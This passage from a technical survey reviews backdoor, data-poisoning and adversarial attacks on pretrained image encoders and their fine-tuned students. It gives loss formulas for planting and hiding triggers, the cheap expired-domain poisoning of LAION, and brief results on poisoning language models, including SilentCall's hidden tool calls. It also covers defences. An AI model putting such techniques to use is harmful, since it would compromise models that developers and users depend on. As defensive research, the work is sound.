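The first term keeps the trigger from producing the target class in the original model. Here p is the original model's probability for that class. The second term makes the trigger work on the practice students. No pixel value may change by more than 8 out of 255.

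Next, the attacker trains the encoder with four losses at once. Two train it to perform the new task on clean images and to classify triggered images as the target class. The other two penalise changes to its weights and to its outputs on the original task. In the standard setup, 5% of the new task's images carry the trigger.

The attacker then hides the backdoor. The training continues, but in place of the loss that taught the backdoor there is now

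max(0, 2 + zₜ − maxⱼ≠ₜ zⱼ),

where zⱼ is the score that a triggered image gets for class j. This loss reaches zero only when some other class beats the target by at least 2.

On a ResNet-50 adapted to satellite images, the trigger succeeded 99.51% of the time before the hiding stage, 0.01% after it, and 87.05% after the developer fine-tuned the whole network on clean images. The student model's accuracy on clean images was 92.87%, similar to that of students with the other backdoors.

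The low rate of 0.01% does not show that the encoder treated triggered images like ordinary ones. The hidden model classified only 2.09% of ordinary satellite images correctly, about the same as guessing among 45 classes. The trigger did not push images into "parking lot", but the model could not recognise parking lots either.

Fine-tuning may undo the concealment rather than complete the backdoor. In tests on house numbers, Jin and colleagues set the weight of the loss term that hides the backdoor to zero, and the backdoor still succeeded 52.35% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 59.21% at the normal weight. They say they have not established the mechanism that brings the backdoor back.

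There is better evidence for what makes the backdoor last. During the second stage, the encoder learned the backdoor much faster than the new task. Its attack success rate passed 90% while its clean accuracy was still around 20%. Jin and colleagues saved encoders at different points and found that those with higher accuracy on the new task tended to have more durable backdoors, with a correlation of 0.54. They suggest that learning the backdoor and the new task together puts the backdoor in features that the developer's task also needs, so fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite it.

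Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the trigger. Random noise and a wave pattern could both reach high success rates before fine-tuning, but training on clean data largely erased their effect. Only the trigger calculated from practice student models remained reliable.

More training data did not necessarily remove the backdoor. On house numbers, the developer had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, and the attack still succeeded 55.29% of the time. Training on the images the attacker had used, without the trigger and with their correct labels, did remove it. The success rate fell to 7.22% when the developer had three quarters of those images and to zero with all of them. Few developers could do this, since they would not know which images the attacker had used.

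Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA once, on a ResNet-18 adapted to recognize house numbers. The attack succeeded 54.98% of the time with 96.21% clean accuracy, although the developer trained only 2.54% of the parameters. That success rate is close to the 54.10% average after full fine-tuning, but one run is not enough to tell whether the attack works reliably with LoRA.

### Older attacks under full fine-tuning

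Jin and colleagues retested four earlier attacks in the same settings. The attacker and the developer used separate images from the same dataset, and the developer trained the whole network. Each cell gives the success rate before and after fine-tuning:

| Attack | House numbers, ResNet-18 | Satellite images, ResNet-50 | Satellite images, CLIP | Tumours, ResNet-50 | Tumours, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
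| Poison-then-Hide | 7.2% → 54.1% | 0.0% → 87.1% | 6.1% → 60.4% | 57.6% → 97.8% | 12.9% → 73.3% |
| FAB | 99.9% → 52.3% | 97.3% → 22.4% | 100% → 2.0% | 63.3% → 97.4% | 100% → 59.9% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 11.7% → 53.8% | 7.0% → 12.3% | 2.1% → 2.1% | 83.3% → 97.3% | 54.7% → 53.1% |
| Latent backdoor | Not reported | 1.3% → 2.3% | 0.7% → 1.9% | 55.5% → 50.7% | 46.1% → 49.4% |
| NeuBA | Not reported | 97.8% → 7.5% | 98.1% → 9.3% | 53.5% → 0.9% | 46.8% → 0.8% |

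Poison-then-Hide performs far better than the other attacks on satellite images. Hibernated Backdoor does about as well on house numbers and, like Poison-then-Hide, is mostly inactive before fine-tuning. Three attacks perform almost equally well on the two-class tumour task with ResNet-50, but the usual measure is unreliable there.

NeuBA has no target class, so for this attack Jin and colleagues count every triggered image that the student misclassifies. On satellite images with ResNet-50, the student misclassified 7.46% of triggered images, and its ordinary error rate was 7.43%. Fine-tuning had therefore removed essentially all of the trigger's effect.

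The comparison is fairer to some attacks than to others. Latent backdoors were designed for frozen layers, and FAB was designed for language models. Gloaguen and colleagues kept FAB's behaviour close to normal before fine-tuning, but the version adapted for image models was often fully active from the start, so some of its weakness may come from the adaptation.

Jin and colleagues then tested the attacks on new sources of data. For satellite images, the developer used a different dataset from the attacker's. For tumours, the developer trained on images from three hospitals and tested the student on a fourth. The table uses the stricter flip rate, which counts only wrong predictions that the trigger caused:

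| Attack | Satellite images, ResNet-50 | Satellite images, CLIP | Satellite images, DINOv2 | Tumours, ResNet-50 | Tumours, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 87.46% | 48.91% | 39.74% | 71.81% | 40.47% |
| FAB | 17.93% | 0.27% | 5.29% | 58.34% | 23.15% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 12.33% | 0.02% | 3.38% | 63.26% | 13.94% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.14% | 0.62% | 0.87% | 1.89% | 2.49% |
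| NeuBA | 0.41% | 1.34% | 1.23% | 0.34% | 0.46% |

DINOv2 is an image encoder trained without labels. Poison-then-Hide again does best in every column, but its lead over Hibernated Backdoor on tumours with ResNet-50 is modest. For CLIP on tumours, it beat the next best attack by 17 points on flip rate, but its lead on the usual measure was not statistically significant over ten paired runs.

### How much the attacker must know

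The two 2026 papers disagree about whether an attacker can do without knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues report success rates above 99% on datasets that their attacker never saw. Jin and colleagues claim success only on related tasks, and their flip rate fell to 0.04% when the attacker prepared for house numbers and the developer fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Neither group tested the other's attack, and their experiments differ in several ways:

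| | Dormant Backdoor | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP in three sizes | ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2 |
| Attacker's data | ImageNet, or other classes from the developer's dataset | Labelled images for the expected type of task |
| Developer's data | Normally 16 images per class | Much larger training sets in the main tests |
| Main training method | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
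| Main measure | Usual success rate | Usual success rate and flip rate |
| Target class | The first class of each dataset | A class with the same meaning in both datasets |

The choice of model does not explain the difference. Jin and colleagues found CLIP harder to attack than ResNet-50, and suggest that its features change more during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used CLIP throughout and still reported higher success rates than Jin and colleagues did.

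The training method is a more likely explanation. LoRA on 16 images per class leaves most of the backdoor intact, as BadCLIP's high success rates show. Full fine-tuning on a large dataset can change the encoder much more. The single LoRA run for Poison-then-Hide is inconclusive because the attacker had prepared for the same task.

The measure probably matters less for the results after fine-tuning, because leaving out images that already belong to the target class hardly changes a 99% success rate on a dataset with dozens of classes. The rates before fine-tuning are harder to interpret. Oxford Pets has 37 classes of similar size, so a trigger with no effect should leave about 2.7% of all test images in the first class, but Li and colleagues report 0.12%. They may have left out images of the target class without mentioning it, or the target may not have been one of the 37 classes.

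Li and colleagues do not explain how the attacker's target corresponds to the developer's first class. In the standard class lists, the first class is a fish called the tench in ImageNet and apple pie in Food101. An attacker who uses only ImageNet and knows nothing about the developer's task has no obvious way to direct triggered images to "apple pie".

*BadCLIP* (2023), from which Li and colleagues take their method of splitting classes, may offer an answer. It chose the first class of the attacker's training set as the target and kept using it in tests on other datasets. If Dormant Backdoor did the same, the students' possible answers had to include the attacker's target. The attack would then need no examples of the developer's task, but it would still work only if the developer's classes included the target. The argument about "dog" has the same limitation, since a flower classifier has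 no "dog" class.

It is also unclear whether the student models had new heads. Li and colleagues measured the attack on each new dataset before fine-tuning, which requires a classifier that already works. CLIP can provide one from sentences that name the classes. If the experiments used such a classifier, they do not show that the backdoor survives a randomly initialised head trained on the developer's data.

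The failure on handwritten digits shows that sharing a target class may not be enough. Jin and colleagues first tested students fine-tuned on house numbers, where the flip rate was 45.22%, on handwritten digits without further training. The flip rate dropped to 1.07%, although the students still classified 89.18% of the handwritten digits correctly. Changing the images was therefore enough to defeat the trigger, even before any training on the new dataset. Flowers and food may be a smaller change for a backdoor planted with ImageNet, which contains colour photographs of many kinds of object.

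A decisive experiment would fix one altered CLIP encoder, one trigger and one target class before anyone chose the developers' tasks. The attacker would use only ImageNet. The developers would then train new heads on tasks that include the target class in similar photographs, tasks that include it in a very different style, and tasks that omit it. They would use both LoRA and full fine-tuning for each task, with small and large datasets. The experiment would also include Poison-then-Hide and a clean encoder tested with the same trigger as comparisons, and would repeat each combination several times.

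For tasks with the target class, the flip rate would measure how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen label. For tasks without it, researchers could measure whether triggered images move into any single class. If Dormant Backdoor worked only in the first group, it would depend on the task much as Poison-then-Hide does. If it also worked in the second, the attacker would need to predict the class but not what the images look like. If triggered images gathered in one class even in the third group, the attacker could disrupt student models without knowing their tasks, but would still have to find out which label the trigger produced.

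## Poisoned data in the teacher's training

Downloading an encoder from a trusted publisher protects a developer from copies that a stranger has altered, but not from a backdoor already in the original. Publishers often train teachers on pictures and text collected from the web, where an attacker may have planted examples that create a backdoor during training. The publisher then unknowingly releases a teacher that contains it.

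A data poisoner supplies only a small share of the training examples, known as the poisoning rate. Someone who edits the weights can choose the loss and keep training until the trigger works, but a poisoner must guess how the poisoned examples will affect someone else's training and cannot fix a failed attempt before release.

Contrastive training has no class head for the developer to discard, so the planted examples act on the features themselves.

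### Planting pictures with false captions

Let f be CLIP's image encoder, g its text encoder and s the cosine similarity. For a batch of pictures xᵢ with captions cᵢ, the loss for picture xᵢ is

−log( exp(s(f(xᵢ), g(cᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(f(xᵢ), g(cⱼ))/τ) ),

where τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The loss falls as the picture's vector moves towards its own caption's vector and away from the other captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption.

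In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) put a small checkerboard patch on many unrelated pictures and paired them with captions about the target, such as basketball. Training pulls both the patched pictures and genuine basketball photographs towards basketball captions, so the two groups can end up with similar features. The patch is the only thing the patched pictures have in common, so the encoder learns to respond to it.

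Training could also reduce the loss by moving the caption's vector towards the picture's, which would leave the image encoder clean. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions. Changing the image encoder's response to one patch is easier than moving all the captions' vectors.

One study trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With 300 planted picture-caption pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the trigger succeeded about 50% of the time on ImageNet classifiers that used sentences as classes. Without a trigger, three planted pairs were enough to make 40% of the models put one chosen picture in a chosen class, out of 1,000. Neither attack significantly reduced clean accuracy.

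The results are less certain for a developer who trains a new head. Carlini and Terzis also trained linear heads on the features of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attack on a single picture worked on these heads whenever it worked on the sentence classifier, but the backdoor sometimes worked only on the sentence classifier. They do not explain the difference, which is possibly because the planted pairs pull triggered pictures towards captions, whereas a trained head learns boundaries between photographs.

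The trigger clearly changed the features, though. The features of pairs of triggered pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary pictures. Even a head that didn't predict the attacker's target label would therefore probably give many triggered pictures the same label.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the attack on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pictures that were still online. With 0.01% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time on a ResNet-50 with a sentence classifier. With 0.1% poisoned, it succeeded 99.8% of the time on a vision transformer. They also tested a version that added the patch only to pictures whose captions already named the target, so that no caption was false. With 0.07% poisoned, this version succeeded 95.0% of the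 time on the ResNet-50 but only 19.0% on the transformer. Nearly all these models classified 15–17% of ImageNet pictures correctly, far below the public CLIP encoders that developers download, so the success rates may not apply to those encoders.

### Joining two pictures together

Image-only training has no captions to falsify, so *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) instead exploits the random cropping in contrastive training. The attacker takes the picture that the student should misclassify and places it beside, above or below a picture of the target class to form a single image. One random crop may then show mostly the first picture and another mostly the second, and training gives the two crops similar features.

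The attacker does not need to know the encoder's architecture, loss or other training data. They do need pictures of the target class, and Liu and colleagues took 50 from the student's own test set. They planted joined pictures at a rate of 1%, which meant 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They then trained a one-layer head on the encoder's features. The success rates below are the share of ten trials in which the student put one chosen picture, without a trigger, in the chosen class:

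| Student's task | Teacher trained on CIFAR-10 | Teacher trained on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10 objects, 10 classes | 80% | 70% |
| Face masks, 2 classes | 90% | 100% |
| Satellite images, 10 classes | 50% | 40% |

Most students' clean accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less. As with BadEncoder, the attack worked poorly when the student did not recognise the target class well. On STL-10, it succeeded only 11% of the time with "dog" as the target, and the student classified 49.5% of dog images correctly.

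Liu and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image. They put the patch on pictures from other classes, then joined these to pictures of airplanes. At the same 1% rate, the STL-10 student classified 96.54% of triggered pictures as airplanes. This is direct evidence that poisoned data alone can plant a backdoor that works with a new head, although the teacher had learned from only 50,000 small pictures. Poisoning 1% of a web collection of 400 million pictures would be hard, since it would take 4 million planted pictures.

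The method also depends on knowing the student's task. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) retested six image-only attacks and concluded that PoisonedEncoder was unsuitable for planting a general backdoor in an encoder. Several of the others had low success rates or worked only with certain datasets or training methods. Even so, images with the trigger had similar features whatever they originally showed.

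Two newer attacks were more reliable across datasets and training methods. One, from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), succeeded more than half the time when 0.2% of the training data was poisoned. When adapted to captioned pictures, its success rate reached 100% with 250 planted examples, or 0.05% of the training set.

### Getting the examples into a dataset

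*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply poison popular datasets such as LAION-400M. The maintainers of these datasets publish web addresses and captions instead of pictures, so each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, often years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different pictures.

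An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. The attacker cannot change the captions but can buy domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the intended class 60% of the time. The attack targeted single pictures, so it does not show that 1,000 examples are enough to plant a trigger in a dataset this large.

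Text encoders have a similar weakness. Many text datasets use Wikipedia, which supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training data. Wikipedia's moderators usually remove malicious edits within minutes, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots. Each snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. The snapshot then keeps the edit even after a moderator reverts it.

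Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the domain attack in two datasets and found none. They reported the weakness to the maintainers of ten datasets, and six adopted the integrity checks they recommended. These checks compare each downloaded file with a fingerprint taken when the maintainers first collected it, so they detect later substitutions but not a malicious picture that was already present at that time.

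A publisher can also filter the data before training. Huang and colleagues found that planted pictures tended to have unusually isolated feature vectors. They removed the most isolated 10% of the examples and retrained the model, which cut the attack's success rate to below 1% for most triggers with little effect on clean accuracy. A developer who downloads only the finished encoder cannot filter its training data.

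Liu and colleagues tested other remedies for PoisonedEncoder. Training without random crops cut the attack's success rate to 10%, but the STL-10 student's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 39.1%. Further training on clean images weakened the attack without reducing accuracy, but it required a large set of images that someone had checked.

### How many examples an attacker needs

A fixed poisoning rate requires more planted examples as the dataset grows. If a fixed number is enough, a larger dataset gives no such protection, and it offers the attacker more places to plant them. The best evidence on this question from 2025 and 2026 concerns text generators, not the encoders that developers usually adapt by replacing the head:

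| Work | Model | What varied | Planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Image encoder trained with captions | 50,000 to 3 million pairs | 300 worked at every size, while 75 became less effective above 1 million pairs |
| Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Text generators trained from scratch | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 worked at every size, while 100 did not |
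| *SilentCall* (2026) | Text generator, during fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | None worked below 750, but many did from about 1,000 |
| *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) | Text generators | One to ten strings that must all appear in the trigger | More strings needed more examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 |

Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more data, so the largest model's data included more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened during further training on clean text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the training that turns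 a raw model into an assistant, and they did not replace the models' output layers.

Therefore, 250 poisoned examples is not a general threshold. SilentCall's backdoor, which makes a model issue hidden calls to software tools, needed about four times as many. The attacker also had to keep poisoned examples from outnumbering clean ones, because the model would then misbehave without the trigger and be easier to detect.

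For image encoders, Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the features of triggered images were rather than how often the attack succeeded, and their largest dataset had 3 million pairs. Their results suggest that the number of poisoned images matters more than their proportion of the dataset, but do not establish this for datasets of hundreds of millions. Larger encoders were also easier to poison. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, worked erratically with 5 million, and worked consistently with 30 million.

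### Harmful associations without an attacker

Web data can create something like a backdoor by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption. They then searched for a pattern that would make a model recognise this cake in other pictures. The pattern they found succeeded 98.92% of the time on a public encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. This result alone does not prove that the cake pictures were the cause, because an optimised pattern can sometimes work on a model trained without such repetition.

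Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested more directly whether a teacher's unwanted associations reach the student. They added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing the labels, so that the square became a sign of "dog". They trained a ResNet-18 teacher on the modified dataset and adapted it to a range of new tasks whose training data contained no yellow squares. They then counted how often adding the square changed a correct prediction to any wrong class, and ran the same test on students of a clean teacher for comparison.

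With a frozen encoder, the square caused more errors in students of the altered teacher on every task. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but did not remove it. When fully fine-tuned, other architectures resisted it better than ResNet-18. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the teacher more sensitive to it, but did not consistently make the student more sensitive.

As in the sticker-feature example, training on clean data can leave the response to an absent pattern largely unchanged. In a linear classifier, one training step on an input x with label y changes the weights w by

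−η(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where η is the learning rate and σ converts a score into a probability. Every step is a multiple of x, so training never changes w·v if the direction v, such as the yellow square, is at right angles to every input in the student's data. The same can happen in the layers that a developer keeps from the teacher, but only approximately, because a deep network's layers affect one another.

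Salman and colleagues then tried to correct the association by adding the square equally to pictures from every class in the student's training data, so that the square no longer predicted any class. This removed the effect under full fine-tuning, but not entirely with a frozen encoder. Developers could use this remedy only if they already knew what the trigger looked like.

Cleaning the data worked less well for associations that occur naturally. Salman and colleagues trained a teacher to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then adapted it on a new set with 2,500 faces from each group. The student still tended to judge men as old and women as young, even after full fine-tuning. Gender may be harder to unlearn than a yellow square because many facial features that indicate gender also help to indicate age.

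In another experiment, the teacher learned to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which people appeared only with dogs. The student trained on 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people. Adding people to the test pictures still affected the student's predictions, with both frozen and full training.

The researchers had deliberately unbalanced the training data for both of those teachers, but the ordinary ImageNet dataset produced the same problem. Models trained on it associate a chain-like pattern with its "chainlink fence" class and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues adapted such a model to CIFAR-10, which has neither class, and overlaid these patterns on the test pictures. The student's predictions shifted heavily towards particular CIFAR-10 classes, whether or not the encoder was frozen. Models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift,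 so the students had inherited the associations from ImageNet.

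## Attacks that use the teacher's public weights unaltered

A student can be vulnerable even if nobody has tampered with its teacher. Anyone can download the public teacher and calculate how it responds to an input, so an attacker may know most of a student's weights without seeing the student. Downloading the teacher from a trusted publisher does not remove this risk, because the weights are still public.

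An attacker can use knowledge of the teacher's public weights to design an input that a trained student misclassifies, or a training example that causes a student to learn an error.

### Copying another image's features

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Making one normally requires that model's weights or many queries to it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, needed neither because they did all the calculations on the teacher.

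Their attacker starts with a source image xₛ, such as a speed-limit sign, and a target image xₜ, such as a stop sign. Let h(x) be the output of the teacher's layer K. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(xₜ)‖, subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P,

where d measures how much the image has visibly changed and P is the limit on that change. This is the collision argument for a student whose first K layers are frozen, except that the attacker alters the image instead of the encoder. In practice the features do not match exactly, because P restricts the changes.

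Wang and colleagues used an index of structural dissimilarity for d. The index is 0 for identical images and rises as their patterns of brightness and contrast diverge. They chose P for each task so that they could not see the changes themselves. Altering each image took about two minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows how often the student put the altered image in the target image's class (targeted) or in any wrong class (untargeted). For the untargeted attack, the attacker tried five target images and kept the closest match.

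| Student's task | Layers frozen | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| 43 traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| 102 kinds of flower | None of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked best on students whose developer had trained only the head. The four students also differ in task, and not all of them share a teacher or a value of P, but another test suggests that freezing the teacher's layers matters most. Wang and colleagues built a second student for the same 102 kinds of flower from a different teacher, this time training only the head. With the same limit on visible changes, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time.

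The attacker also has to choose which layer's features to match. On faces, targeted attacks succeeded more than 88% of the time at layer 13 or later, but at most 1.2% of the time at layer 10 or earlier. Early layers' features, such as edges and lines, are hard to imitate without visibly changing the image. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer.

Full fine-tuning did not always protect the student from the attack. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial that adapts a teacher to tell ants from bees. The attack fooled the fully fine-tuned student 87.4% of the time and the head-only version 88.0% of the time. They attribute the similar results to the short training and low learning rate, which barely changed the encoder. Because there are only two classes, any mistake also counts as a targeted success.

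Developers with little data may have no good alternative to freezing the teacher's layers. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 images per person, the student with only its output layer trained still reached 97.69% accuracy, but training two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1%.

### Identifying the teacher

The attacker must first find out which public model the student came from. A linear head computes Wv + b, so if an image's features v are all zero, the output is just the biases b. In the students that Wang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced nearly equal outputs for every class, while ordinary images produced very uneven ones.

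For each candidate teacher, the attacker makes an image that produces near-zero features on that teacher and sends it to the student. They then use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all values are equal, to measure how uneven the student's outputs are. In a test with seven students and seven candidate teachers, the coefficient was below 0.06 for the correct teacher and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The method could even distinguish two releases of Google's InceptionV3. However, it needs the student's score for every class, and it works only if the developer trained only the head.

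*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that infers which teacher a student uses from only the student's top label for each image. For each candidate teacher, the attacker pairs ordinary photographs with created images that have nearly the same features according to that teacher. If the student often gives both images in a pair the same label, it probably uses that teacher.

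With 100 pairs per candidate, this method identified the teacher of all 126 students tested. Fifty pairs were also enough, which means 700 queries for seven candidates. The method was less reliable when the real teacher was not on the list, and wrongly identified a candidate as the teacher for 5 of 18 such students. Fine-tuning tended to make identification harder, especially for networks with batch normalisation.

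### Attacks without a target image

The mimicry attack requires a picture of someone or something the student recognises. An intruder trying to get past a face-recognition lock may not have a photograph of anyone on the authorised list, but Rezaei and Liu (2019) showed in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* that the intruder may not need one.

Attackers alter an image until one of its features is around 1,000 and all the others are zero. A linear head then gives each class a score of roughly 1,000 times its weight on that feature. If the weight is 0.02 for one employee and 0.01 for another, the scores are 20 and 10, and softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities, gives the first employee a probability of 99.995%. If the feature had a more ordinary value of 24, the scores would be 0.48 and 0.24, and the probability would be only 56%.

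To make such an image for feature i, the attacker minimises

(vᵢ − 1,000)² + 0.01 Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(0, vⱼ)²,

where v is the image's feature vector. The second term ignores negative values because the encoder's next step turns them into zeros. The attacker repeats this for different features, since each may favour a different class. The calculation involves no student, so the same images can be used against every student of that teacher.

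Rezaei and Liu tested this on a public face model with 4,096 features. They counted an image as successful if the student assigned it to any person with over 99% confidence. When the student recognized five people, 87.82% of the crafted images succeeded, compared with 12.60% of photographs of random strangers. Limiting login attempts would do little, because the first one would usually work. Impersonating one particular person could take longer. The attacker needed about 48 images on average to match all five people at least once, and 413 when the student recognized 20 people.

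Adding a "none of these" class to the student helped only partly. In Rezaei and Liu's comparison, the attack still succeeded 78.24% of the time. More training examples for the extra class cut this to 41.40%, but the student's accuracy fell to 87.72%.

A simple check on the features worked better. The largest feature value for a normal face averaged about 24 and never exceeded 48, so a student model could reject any image with a value far above that range. When the attacker limited the feature to 50, the attack almost never succeeded.

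*Headless Horseman* (2020) introduced an attack that starts with an ordinary image and needs no information about the student's classes. The attacker runs the image through the teacher, including its original head, and picks another class that the teacher ranks highly. The attacker then alters the image until the teacher scores that class highest, even if none of the teacher's classes describes the image correctly. The alterations shift the features, which may also change the student's prediction.

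In the paper's test, a student used a frozen ImageNet encoder to classify CIFAR-10 images. The attack raised the student's error rate from 22.10% to 66.19% while changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so only about half of the increase came from the attack's design.

Wang and colleagues had much less success when they attacked the teacher's original classes. Fewer than 0.3% of their examples fooled any of the four students. Their method looks for the smallest change that crosses one of the teacher's class boundaries, which may leave the features almost unchanged. *Headless Horseman* keeps altering the image for a fixed number of steps, which may explain why its changes affect the student more.

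### Full fine-tuning as a defence

Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, adapted the attack by Rezaei and Liu to ordinary photographs and tested it on fully fine-tuned students. They used a ResNet-18 teacher trained on ImageNet and measured how often the attack made a student misclassify an image that it had previously classified correctly. Each cell gives the student's clean accuracy first and the attack's success rate second:

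| Student's task | Head only | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch | Renofeation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 84.2% / 96.1% | 81.8% / 89.4% | 70.8% / 6.0% | 78.1% / 9.8% |
| Bird species | 67.0% / 96.5% | 77.7% / 50.3% | 69.8% / 6.1% | 79.0% / 3.4% |
| Human actions | 73.6% / 92.5% | 77.2% / 73.8% | 51.9% / 5.8% | 79.1% / 7.2% |
| Indoor scenes | 72.5% / 89.0% | 75.4% / 54.8% | 59.9% / 6.7% | 76.8% / 11.1% |
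| Flowers | 88.5% / 86.4% | 95.7% / 14.1% | 87.4% / 3.0% | 95.6% / 2.9% |

Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success on every task, but flowers were the only task where it prevented most errors. The attack worked better when a student's weights and features stayed closer to the teacher's. The dog photographs come from ImageNet itself, so fine-tuning on them probably changes the encoder less than usual.

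However, Chin and colleagues obtained these rates by letting each pixel value change by up to 40% of its full range, which a person would easily notice. Their results show that a fully fine-tuned student inherits weaknesses from its teacher, but not that an attacker can exploit them without obvious changes to the image.

Chin and colleagues' defence, Renofeation, starts the student from random weights and trains it to imitate the teacher's features while learning the new task. It randomly drops some features and averages the weights from different points in training, so that the student does not copy the teacher too closely. Accuracy was close to that of full fine-tuning on most tasks, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as on students trained from scratch. However, training takes longer, at 90,000 steps instead of 30,000 for the parts that the paper reports, and the student lost nearly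 four points of accuracy on the dog task.

### Attacks on newer encoders

Later work has extended these attacks to other kinds of encoder. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) uses public video models to attack systems built on them, without knowledge of the new task or its data. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) computes a single pattern using one encoder for tissue images. Adding this pattern to images also reduced classification accuracy with six other encoders whose weights were not used to compute it, so an attacker may not always need to identify the teacher.

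Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, returned to feature mimicry but trained a second network to do the altering. The attacker chooses one target picture xₜ, which the paper calls the threat image, and trains a generator G to minimise

2‖f(x + G(x)) − f(xₜ)‖ + ‖G(x)‖,

where f is the public encoder. The first term moves the features of any image x towards those of the threat image, and the second keeps the changes small. Once trained, the generator can alter new images without a separate optimisation for each one. Using a different alteration for each image was essential, since one shared pattern often failed.

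Lei and colleagues tested ten encoders on three ten-class tasks. They counted an attack as successful when the student gave the altered image the same label as the threat image. Average success rates across the encoders ranged from 60.83% to 100%, depending on which datasets the attacker and developer used. Average success rates against six fine-tuned encoders were 84–100%.

That is far above the 1.1% that Wang and colleagues measured on a 102-class flower task, but the ten encoders were small ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and tasks with ten classes are easier to attack than tasks with 102. The results for CLIP, with success rates between 67.67% and 100%, are more relevant to current practice.

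Lei and colleagues call this the first targeted attack that does not depend on the student's task. However, the attacker does not control the label. When the threat image showed a sheep, the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, neither of which has a sheep class. The students assigned the sheep to one of their existing classes and gave the altered images the same wrong label. As with NeuBA, the attacker can send many inputs to one class without knowing in advance which class it will be.

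### Defences and their costs

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against their own attack. The simpler one deletes random pixels before classification, repeats this three times and takes a majority vote. On faces, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut targeted success from 92.6% to 30.3%, but it reduced clean accuracy to 91.4%. On irises, deleting 2% reduced accuracy to 51.93%. An attacker who knows about this defence can simulate the deletions while making the attack image.

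The other defence retrains the student so that its features differ from the teacher's by at least a set amount. On faces, this cut the success rate of targeted attacks to 30.87% and left accuracy at 95.69%. On irises, targeted success fell to 12.6% and accuracy rose slightly. The Gini test could also no longer identify the teacher from the retrained students. Retraining the face model took two hours instead of a few minutes. Untargeted attacks still succeeded over 90% of the time on both tasks.

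*Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses untargeted attacks by adding a second check. For example, if the student predicts "stop", five smaller networks also classify the image, each trained to distinguish stop signs from one other class. The system rejects the image if any of them picks the other class. To make these networks unlike the teacher, Wu and colleagues removed connections from each that were rarely used for its two classes.

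This system rejected about 90% of adversarial images on both faces and traffic signs, while the earlier defences stopped only about 20% and 40% of untargeted attacks. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 10 percentage points. But the full design needs a network for every pair of classes, or 903 networks for 43 traffic signs.

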